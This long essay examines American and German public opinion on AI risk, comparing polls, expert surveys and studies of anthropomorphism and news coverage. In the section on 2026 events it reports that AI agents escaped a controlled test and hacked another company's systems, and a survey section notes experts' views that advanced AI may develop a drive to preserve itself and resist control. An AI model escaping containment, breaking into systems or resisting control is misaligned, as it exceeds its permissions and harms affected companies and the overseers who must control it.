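| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73 |
| Is there at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Politico, in Anadolu Agency, September 2026 | 63 |
| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | YouGov, February to March 2026 | 41 |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, in Jain, May to June 2026 | 27 |
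| Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? (chose AI) | YouGov, August 2025 | 16 |
| What are your top two issues? (named AI) | The Argument, in Jain, May to June 2026 | 6 |

The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording doesn't explain every gap in the table. The two figures from The Argument are the safest to compare because the same voters gave both answers in the same week.

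Other measures of salience give similar results. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29 per cent named the government or its leaders and 20 per cent immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. At the midterm elections in November, after a summer and autumn of alarming news about AI, about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) adds that about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

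These figures may understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who expects AI to take their job may answer "the economy", and someone who fears deepfakes may answer "democracy". Ortutay and Sanders also note that data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, became prominent in major races before the midterms. Someone who votes against a candidate because of data centre noise is voting on an AI issue, though not on the risk of extinction.

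One reason worry about AI doesn't become salience is that people see the risks as distant from them personally. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55 per cent reported high concern about AI's effect on society, but only 35 per cent about its effect on their own lives. Overall, 43 per cent were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves. YouGov found a similar gap over jobs in August 2025, when 62 per cent of respondents thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22 per cent of those with a job were very or fairly worried about their own.

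Jain argues that the danger from AI stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. His example is abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The Argument's data on jobs offer some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

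Helplessness may also matter. Theusch told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI. Psychic numbing is another possible explanation, but little polling supports either.

Very few voters rank any AI issue high enough for one AI worry to push another off their list of priorities. This weakens one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which fear of extinction reduces voters' concern about bias or fraud. AI risks may still compete for the attention of journalists and officials, who often spend time on subjects that voters rank low.

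### How wording and order change the answers

Polls can give different pictures of the same public depending on the question. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 69.5 per cent of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two shares add up to more than 121 per cent, so at least a fifth of people must hold both views, and reporting either figure alone could mislead readers about how people feel.

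Part of the problem is that people can say they "agree" or are "concerned" without weighing one risk against another. A respondent can be somewhat concerned that something *could* happen even if they think the chance is tiny, which helps to explain the 73 per cent at the top of the table. Asking people to choose makes them compare risks, but limiting the number of choices also affects the results. From the list of extinction causes, 56 per cent of Democrats chose climate change and 12 per cent chose AI, while 12 per cent of Republicans chose climate change and 18 per cent chose AI. Democrats were not necessarily less worried about AI, because many had used one of their three choices on climate change.

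The format of a question about feelings also affects the answers. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), American adults ticked every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47 per cent ticked "concerned" while 54 per cent ticked "cautious". In Pew's survey a few months later, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and another 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited, so nearly nine in ten gave an answer that included concern. Pew put the word "concerned" in every option, whereas people in the YouGov poll had to select it.

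Offering a "not sure" option may change some answers more than others. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow, and 16 per cent were not sure. In the Associated Press poll of September, which reported no "not sure" answer, 64 per cent said too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. If opinion did not change between the polls, most undecided people chose "about right" or "too slow" when they had to choose. But opinion may have changed, and that could have offset the effect of leaving out the "not sure" option.

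Results can differ by several points between similar polls from the same firm. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Independents thought so, which means the overall figure must have been several points lower. A small change in wording, sampling error or both could account for the drop.

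Question order has a similar effect. A question about escaped AI agents brings a frightening case to mind, so people may give a gloomier answer if the next question is about AI's overall effect. Pollsters deal with this by asking general questions first or shuffling the rest. Clearer Thinking did both. It asked participants for their overall level of concern before showing them 16 problems, in a random order for each person. In YouGov's published results from August 2025, the extinction list comes before the questions about AI. More people might have picked AI from the list if the AI questions had come first.

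### A rise in concern, and a split between the parties

Because small differences in wording affect answers so much, only questions worded the same way each time can show a trend. Our World in Data, a research site that collects long-run statistics, notes that comparable data on attitudes to AI over many years are rare. Pew's question about concern and excitement provides one of the few good series.

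| Year | More concerned than excited, all US adults (per cent) | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 59 |

Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT launched, and overall it has hardly changed since. Among younger adults, however, it has risen by 16 points since 2024, and for the first time a majority of them are more concerned than excited.

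Young people's greater gloom about AI is a puzzle for the idea that people fear AI because it is new. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, so they should have got used to AI sooner than older people. The evidence on whether using AI reduces worry is mixed. Marketplace reports that heavy users in the Chapman survey worried less, but nobody knows whether familiarity calmed them or calmer people chose to use AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried. Young people also have a concrete reason to be gloomier. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years, and they have most of their working lives ahead of them.

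Liberals and conservatives have also diverged, which the national average doesn't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives.

The partisan split seems to have opened late. Clearer Thinking found no effect of political views on overall concern in October 2025, though its sample of 403 people could have missed a small one. In the YouGov technology survey a few months later, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans worried that a technology would end the human race. The gap was wider on a related question in September 2026, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*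 (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Politico's poll that month found a smaller gap, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Between late 2024 and August 2026, Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence in AI. When Rutgers asked whether people trusted AI to act in the public interest, the share with confidence in it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. The overall figure barely moved from 46 per cent.

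Control of the White House changed between those surveys. President Trump has promoted AI as a national priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, and people often take their view of a technology from politicians they trust. Democrats may also be judging the people who control AI more than AI itself, since "acting in the public interest" is partly a question about those people. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, also told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

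The psychometric account has trouble explaining this split. AI is equally new and hard to control for Democrats and Republicans, so those traits alone cannot account for why one group's fear rose by 19 points while the other's stayed flat. Social amplification explains it better, because liberals and conservatives hear about AI from different politicians and news outlets. The parties differ in how much they worry, but majorities of both want the government to keep AI under human control.

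### The events of 2026 as signals

A clear example of an event with high signal value came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. In September, a researcher at Anthropic, a rival AI company, resigned over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still works there, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Altman and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for slower development.

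A resignation can give the public the same kind of information as an accident. Outsiders can't inspect a company's safety work, so an insider who quits over it gives them a clue about what an inspection would find. How people interpret the clue depends on whether they trust the person giving it. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

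Concern rose around that time. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a September poll in which 39 per cent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. About seven in ten had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in a week of similar warnings.

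The timing is consistent with the incidents causing the rise but doesn't prove it, and the rise itself may not be real. Each Reuters poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about four, and a three-point change could be chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent said AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, about the same as in March.

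Some of the larger changes also came too early for the September resignation to have caused them. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Pew recorded the jump in young people's concern in June. Gallup (2026) found in its yearly survey with Bentley University that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. The rise among liberals is harder to date because YouGov's two figures are more than three years apart.

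In the same months, candidates were campaigning for the midterms, towns were fighting over data centres, and Trump was publicly opposing a slowdown. Any of these could have made Democrats more worried about AI, even if no agent had escaped. Worry can also affect news exposure, because already anxious people follow AI news more closely and editors give such stories more space when readers are anxious.

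Conservatives' steady 44 per cent is evidence against the simplest version of the signal story, in which everyone who hears of an incident becomes more afraid. It is still consistent with a weaker version, in which an incident raises fear mainly among people whose trusted sources treat it as a warning.

Better evidence would come from asking the same people before and after an incident, and comparing those who heard about it with those who did not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked American adults the same core questions about AI in early spring and again in June and July, providing a baseline from before the September warnings. How long any increase in worry lasts would also help explain it. If the incidents frightened people by being vivid, worry should fade within months, as demand for earthquake insurance does after a quake. It should last, and grow with each new incident,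 if people concluded that the companies do not control their systems.

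## Where the public and experts differ, and whether the difference is a mistake

Polls can show that people are worried about AI, but deciding whether they are too worried requires a standard to compare their fear with. For falls or car crashes, that standard is the number of deaths. Possible AI catastrophes have no such record, so writers often use expert opinion instead. This works only if experts judge risk better than the public does and roughly agree with one another.

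*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the two groups also differed in social and demographic traits associated with risk judgments. According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe), only one earlier study had tested accuracy directly. Its 15 experts came closer than lay people to the true yearly death rates, but knowing how many people a familiar hazard kills is different from foreseeing what a new technology will do.

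### How far apart the two groups are on AI

On average, experts are calmer about AI than the public is. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI researchers to rate the 71 statements from their German survey. The table compares some of the answers, on the same scale from −100 to +100.

| Statement about AI in ten years | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
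|---|---|---|---|---|
| It destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Humans can no longer control it | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| It drives cars independently | 60.2 | 68.9 | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| It destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| It divides society | 43.8 | 42.4 | 58.3 | 46.7 |
| It controls what messages we receive | 65.0 | 51.9 | 65.0 | 56.4 |
| It knows everything about me | 34.6 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
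| Average of all 71 statements | 25.2 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The two groups differ by 56 points on the likelihood of extinction but by only 12 on its risk. The experts mostly thought extinction would not happen within ten years, but their answers don't show what they expect by 2060. They also rated several undramatic harms as riskier than the public did, including social division and AI that knows everything about a person. These ratings are the study's best support for the idea that people fear the wrong things. Still, the two groups ranked the statements similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for how positive or negative each outcome would be.

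Experts also linked risk and benefit less closely than the public did. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The correlation was weaker among experts (−0.30), so more of them thought AI both dangerous and useful. This suggests that a single overall feeling drives lay judgments more than expert ones, as the affect heuristic would predict.

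The expert sample was small, though. Each of the 119 people in it rated 15 statements, so each statement had only about 25 expert ratings, and only 57 of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities. The expert sample was also mostly men, with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample had slightly more women than men and a median age of 51. Older people and women tend to be warier of AI, so some of the gap may come from age and sex rather than expertise. Rowe and Wright found the same flaw in earlier comparisons.

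A larger pair of surveys shows that the gap between the public and experts depends on the harm. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. In 2024, 56 per cent of the public and 25 per cent of the experts were extremely or very concerned about job losses. Both groups were equally concerned about biased decisions, at 55 per cent, and the experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information, at 70 per cent against 66. The experts were also more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62 per cent expecting AI to leave fewer jobs for them, compared with 33 per cent of the public.

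The survey question closest to existential risk was whether AI would cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. The Pew Research Center found that 35 per cent of the public and 20 per cent of the experts thought this extremely or very likely, while 18 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the experts thought it unlikely. "Major harm" could mean anything from deadly accidents to extinction, so the answers can't show whether the public or the experts are right about either risk.

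Experts may also worry less about AI for reasons other than knowledge. Three-quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public, and people generally rate a hazard as less risky when they gain from it. Experts' views also differed by gender, with 63 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women expecting AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years.

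Experts can set a firmer standard for mistakes that AI already makes, because anyone can check whether a chatbot invented a fact. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey that gave 960 Americans scenarios in which AI fails. Eight specialists in responsible AI first evaluated the scenarios to establish which failure each one illustrated. The participants named a wide range of risks, although earlier work had suggested that people know of only a few. Films do not seem to limit what people can see going wrong when they are given a concrete situation.

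### What specialists in AI risk worry about

Most AI researchers don't study AI's dangers, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited people who do. They ran a three-round Delphi study, a poll in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can change their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years.

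To rate a risk's severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who expected serious but limited damage might put 70 points on the middle level and 5 on the top one. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

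Three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities (such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons), competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no new precautions. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

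Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts chose them. Power centralisation followed with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

The two rankings agree on weapons, power and dangerous capabilities but not on much else. Competition between developers tied for first on severity but was not among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth as a concern and only twentieth on severity. This may be partly because specialists rated the severity of risks in their own field, while everyone chose concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick whatever is most salient outside their field. The severity scale also may not capture why experts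 worry about overreliance, which is unlikely to kill a million people but which they may see every day among students or colleagues. Ranks exaggerate the differences too, since only 0.05 points separate the five highest severity scores.

These experts rank dramatic hazards high on both lists. If fearing weapons and dangerous machines makes the public mistaken, then the experts are mistaken too. The experts may be too alarmed, since some volunteered for the study and people who make a career of studying AI risk probably think the risk is high.

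Their probabilities are also easy to misread, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even though it would come nowhere near ending humanity. Forecasting tournaments that set a far higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030.

### Experts disagree about extinction

The Delphi panel disagreed most about the worst outcomes, for which there are no past cases to base an estimate on. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Among well-known computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy has put that probability at 99 per cent and Yann LeCun at less than 1 per cent.

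In Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, so an expert who calls the risk overstated may still take it seriously. Respondents were also split on other questions, with 35 per cent agreeing that humans can always turn off an AI that misbehaves and 51 per cent agreeing that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself.

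These beliefs clustered into two views. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own and a working off switch, while others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Field suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. About 63 per cent knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI would seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. People who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated.

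That correlation was weak, however (−0.23), and worry could just as well lead people to read about the subject. The survey also tested the explanation by having participants read a short text about AI. Some texts argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, while a news article that did not mention the subject served as a baseline. None of the texts changed opinions much, so missing information is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and about ten participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

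Experts disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that "the expert view" is a poor standard for judging the public's fear of it. If LeCun's estimate is right, the 27 per cent of American voters who think extinction likely are badly wrong, but if Yampolskiy's is right, nearly all the other voters are.

Track records don't settle the matter either. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to think extreme outcomes more likely than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, which is a reason to give the specialists' estimates less weight. But forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted.

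### Is dread noise or information?

Even if experts agreed on the probabilities, people could still disagree about how to set priorities. One view is that priorities should follow expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can prevent either 10 deaths from a dreaded chemical or, for the same money, 50 deaths from falls. If it chooses the chemical because voters dread it, 40 more people die. Dread also responds to things unrelated to harm, such as how recently an accident was in the news. On this view, dread only adds noise. It may have done so when the public worried most about chemical waste while US government experts put indoor radon near the top of their list, a contrast that Bostrom describes in *Risk Perceptions*.

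Ranking AI risks by expected deaths does not support the view that extinction gets too much attention and bias too little. Biased hiring software kills almost nobody, so it would rank near the bottom. People usually care about it because it is unfair, and unfairness is one of the traits that make up dread risk. Extinction would rank high, because with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it means eight million expected deaths. To put bias first, a critic has to believe that the chance of extinction is tiny or use a standard other than deaths.

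A broader measure of harm could include money, rights and democracy, but somebody would have to decide how much of one equals how much of another. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and a global collapse of democracy on the same level, but admit these may not be equivalent. Such a scale contains value judgments, as dread does, but makes them explicit.

The opposing view is that dread reflects important things that a death count leaves out. A climber and a person who lives beside a chemical plant may face the same odds of dying, but only the climber chose them. Fairness also matters. The Delphi panel rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing them, so the people who could prevent the harm are mostly not the ones who would suffer it. Ten thousand deaths in one town in a day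 would also destroy the town, which the same number spread over a country in a year would not. And after an irreversible disaster, nobody gets to learn from the mistake. People who give weight to these things aren't miscalculating. Some analysts say that experts and the public have rival kinds of rationality, though Margolis, in *Dealing with Risk*, looks for an explanation beyond that one.

This is a good defence of consent, fairness and the rest, but a weaker one of dread. Dread is a useful guide only if it rises and falls with them. In the rating studies, it does go along with catastrophe and lack of control, but people may call a technology uncontrollable because they already dislike it. Dread also seems to miss some of what it is supposed to detect. AI that favours certain groups of people is plainly unfair, but the German public rated its risk only slightly above average.

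Feelings are also a poor guide to the size of a harm. The German public rated AI destroying humanity about as badly as AI making people lonely, while the experts rated extinction far worse (−80.8 against −47.9). Here at least, the experts' answers look better, regardless of how likely either outcome is.

A government can treat dread as a sign that something besides the death toll is at stake, but dread is a poor measure of how much that thing matters. Officials could instead ask directly whether people agreed to a risk, who bears it, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

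### A very large harm at a low probability

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends attention to existential risk without relying on dread. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

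Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price wants a much stricter limit, based on commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1 in 10 million risk still means 800 expected deaths.

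Price therefore argues that people who want to dismiss an existential risk need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing the risk would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. Similarly, emergency doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

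One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Price replies that this is normal in risk management, where officials often have to rely on rough and disputed expert judgments. Another objection is "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could demand anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price answers that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny and come from leading scientists. This reply is weaker than the first, because it depends on whose probabilities one accepts. Even so, LeCun's "less than 1 per cent" would have to mean far below 1 per cent to fall under Price's limit.

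The example of the doctors also shows the argument's limits. They accept false alarms because an extra test has little downside, but they would not open a patient's chest on the same evidence. The case for studying existential risk is similarly strong because study has little downside. Halting AI development would need stronger evidence, since a halt could delay useful medicines. Price thinks the same community should work on both long-term and near-term risks, and he doesn't claim that long-term risks should come first. He considers the quarrel between the two camps an unnecessary distraction.

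### When nobody agrees on the probability

Ranking risks by expected harm works worst when probabilities are in dispute. If one expert puts the chance of extinction at 0.01 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the expected deaths are 800,000 or 800 million. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is about 5 per cent, which gives 400 million deaths and depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. The geometric mean (the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together) is about 0.3 per cent, which gives 25 million. Both are respectable ways to combine forecasts, but their results differ by a factor of 16. The ranking is meant to keep feelings out of policy, yet it depends on which experts the government consults and how it averages their estimates.

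Arguments from consent and irreversibility depend less on the odds of catastrophe. Even if nobody knows those odds, most people never agreed to the risk, and nobody could reverse an extinction. These are reasons to give the public a say and to prefer steps that leave room to change course. They do not settle how much present benefit a government should give up, or how it should weigh preventing a possible catastrophe against helping people whom a biased system is already harming.

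Price's principle requires less than either, so it is easier to accept under uncertainty. It requires a government to investigate the risk seriously until the evidence is strong enough to dismiss it. A government could do that with a small team of specialists and still spend most of its AI budget on addressing fraud and discrimination.

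## Whether humanlike portrayals of AI make people more afraid

There is good evidence that people see minds in machines, but much less that this frightens them, because a machine that seems to have a mind can also seem like a friend. People who think the public fears the wrong things about AI often blame films, arguing that audiences have watched so many machines turn on their makers that they expect real ones to do the same. That explanation requires both that humanlike portrayals lead people to see a mind in AI and that seeing one frightens them.

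### What people feel when they see a mind

People need very little prompting to see a mind in something. In a classic experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched an animation of a few moving shapes and described pursuit, conflict and escape. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that talked like a therapist, credited it with understanding. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review this research and apply it to the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that because language normally comes from people, fluent text gives a strong impression of a mind even to someone who knows a program wrote it.

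According to one evolutionary explanation, the habit of seeing minds in things should go with fear. Failing to notice a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a bush for one does little harm, so evolution may have favoured people who saw intentions too readily. But people also chat fondly to their dogs and name their cars, so their feelings probably depend on the kind of mind they think they have found.

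Psychologists distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has a lot of agency and puts the mission ahead of the crew's lives. A companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, seems to have feelings and to care about the user. Both are humanlike, but people are likely to find HAL frightening and the companion reassuring.

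### Evidence that a humanlike machine wins trust

In one of the trust studies that Freire and colleagues describe, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to take its advice, and those who credited it with more consciousness were no more likely to. So people seem to trust a machine because it looks competent, not because it seems to feel. The study can't show whether the trust or the impression of competence came first, since people may also think better of a chatbot after it gives them good advice.

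Trusting an AI can do harm when the AI is wrong. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a reasoning test and let them consult an AI assistant, whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. People who got bad advice scored worse than people who had no assistant, and consulting it made people more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave did not vary how humanlike the assistant was, so their experiments show that people defer to AI too readily, but not whether a friendly voice or a name would make them do it more.

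The evidence on affection is more directly relevant. Hu and colleagues found that people who saw their AI companion as more humanlike were also more attached to it. In 582 Reddit posts about mental health and Replika, a companion app, some users wrote as though the chatbot had needs they were obliged to meet, occasionally ahead of their own. People chose to write these posts, so the sample can't show how common such attachment is.

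If people mainly respond to humanlike machines with trust, portraying AI as humanlike could distract them from its immediate harms without frightening them. Scorici and colleagues call one version of this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. A company gives its product a friendly face or personality, and customers pay less attention to the data it collects or the mistakes it makes. Critics of killer-robot stories rarely mention this possibility, though advertisers have more reason to make AI look friendly than dangerous.

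Many of the 21 concerns in Freire and colleagues' review are about misplaced trust, attachment or responsibility. The researchers also list misplaced fear, but call it contested. They think humanlike portrayals may contribute to this fear by making speculative machines easy to picture, but say this still needs to be tested.

### Evidence that an independent machine raises suspicion

The strongest evidence on the fearful side comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they agreed with claims that, for example, governments and companies use AI to monitor everyone, or that AI itself collects information to control humanity. Answers to the two kinds of claim correlated at 0.78, so the researchers combined them into one score. The correlation also helps interpret Quinnipiac's question about both autonomous agents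 and people misusing AI, since a person who suspects one will usually suspect the other.

In a survey of 300 Americans, those who thought AI could operate without human help believed more of these claims (correlation 0.32). Their views on how intelligent AI is made no detectable difference. A survey can't show that perceived independence causes suspicion, so Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments.

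In the experiments, people read about an app that recommends products or a chatbot that answers a bank's customers. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said that the AI did or did not need users to tell it what to do, and whether it said that the AI served its users' interests or the company's. Everyone then rated conspiracy claims about the AI from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The table shows the average ratings.

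| Experiment | Needs users' input | Works without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app (400 Americans) | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot (400 Americans) | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app (797 people in the US and China) | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both changes to the description made people more suspicious in every experiment. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions caused the difference. The effects were moderate. Even people who read the more worrying descriptions disagreed with the claims on average, though less firmly than the others, and all the averages stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

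Zhao and colleagues think that these descriptions raise suspicion by making AI seem a threat to society. The shopping app did seem more of a threat when it worked without instructions (3.31 against 2.66 on a similar scale). For the banking chatbot, the difference was small (3.19 against 2.98), and the statistical test did not support their explanation. Participants rated threat and suspicion in the same sitting, so suspicion may also have made the apps seem threatening.

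The experiments made the AI more independent, not more humanlike. People grew more suspicious of a shopping app that acted by itself, even though it had no face, voice or feelings. Lack of control is one of the traits that make up dread risk, so the classic account of dread can explain this result without anthropomorphism. The banking chatbot was the only AI that held conversations, and making it independent had the smallest effect. But its description also did the least to convince people that it was independent, so this doesn't show that conversation calmed them.

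Stories about killer robots usually combine a human shape, independence and hostile aims. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a machine's independence and whose interests it serves would matter even if it did not look human.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Talking to a chatbot is probably the most humanlike encounter with AI that most people have. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested whether it changes what people think of AI (*P(doom) versus AI optimism*). They recruited 402 American adults online and randomly divided them into two groups. One group talked to ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots, Replika and Anima, for at least ten minutes before taking a survey, and the other took only the survey (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*).

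The conversation did not significantly change people's views of AI, including their views on doom, but it left them less interested in talking to another chatbot. Most people in the study disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

This is evidence only against a quick and fairly large effect in either direction. If the groups were about equal in size, the study could easily have missed a shift of less than a quarter of the typical spread in people's answers. Some participants may have used ChatGPT before, and ten more minutes would hardly change their minds. The experiment also mixed a general assistant with two companions, which might shift people's views in different directions. None of the chatbots was hostile, so the results are little help in predicting the effect of a hostile portrayal.

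Personality did predict people's views. Lonelier and more neurotic people were gloomier about AI's large-scale impact, and people more at ease with technology were more hopeful. Some fear of AI may reflect a person's general outlook, as the American survey that also covered road dangers suggested.

### What the news changed, and what it didn't

Several researchers have studied news coverage of AI because it reaches far more people than experiments do. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites, published from six months before ChatGPT's launch to six months after. A program labelled the kind of situation described in each sentence about AI and the role AI played in it, such as the speaker in "AI said".

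| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with language about danger (per cent) | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Sentences in which AI thinks or speaks (per cent) | 3.22 | 2.33 |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence (per cent) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that does a wide range of tasks as well as people do. Coverage became more alarming while its share of humanlike wording fell and the amount of talk about humanlike abilities stayed the same.

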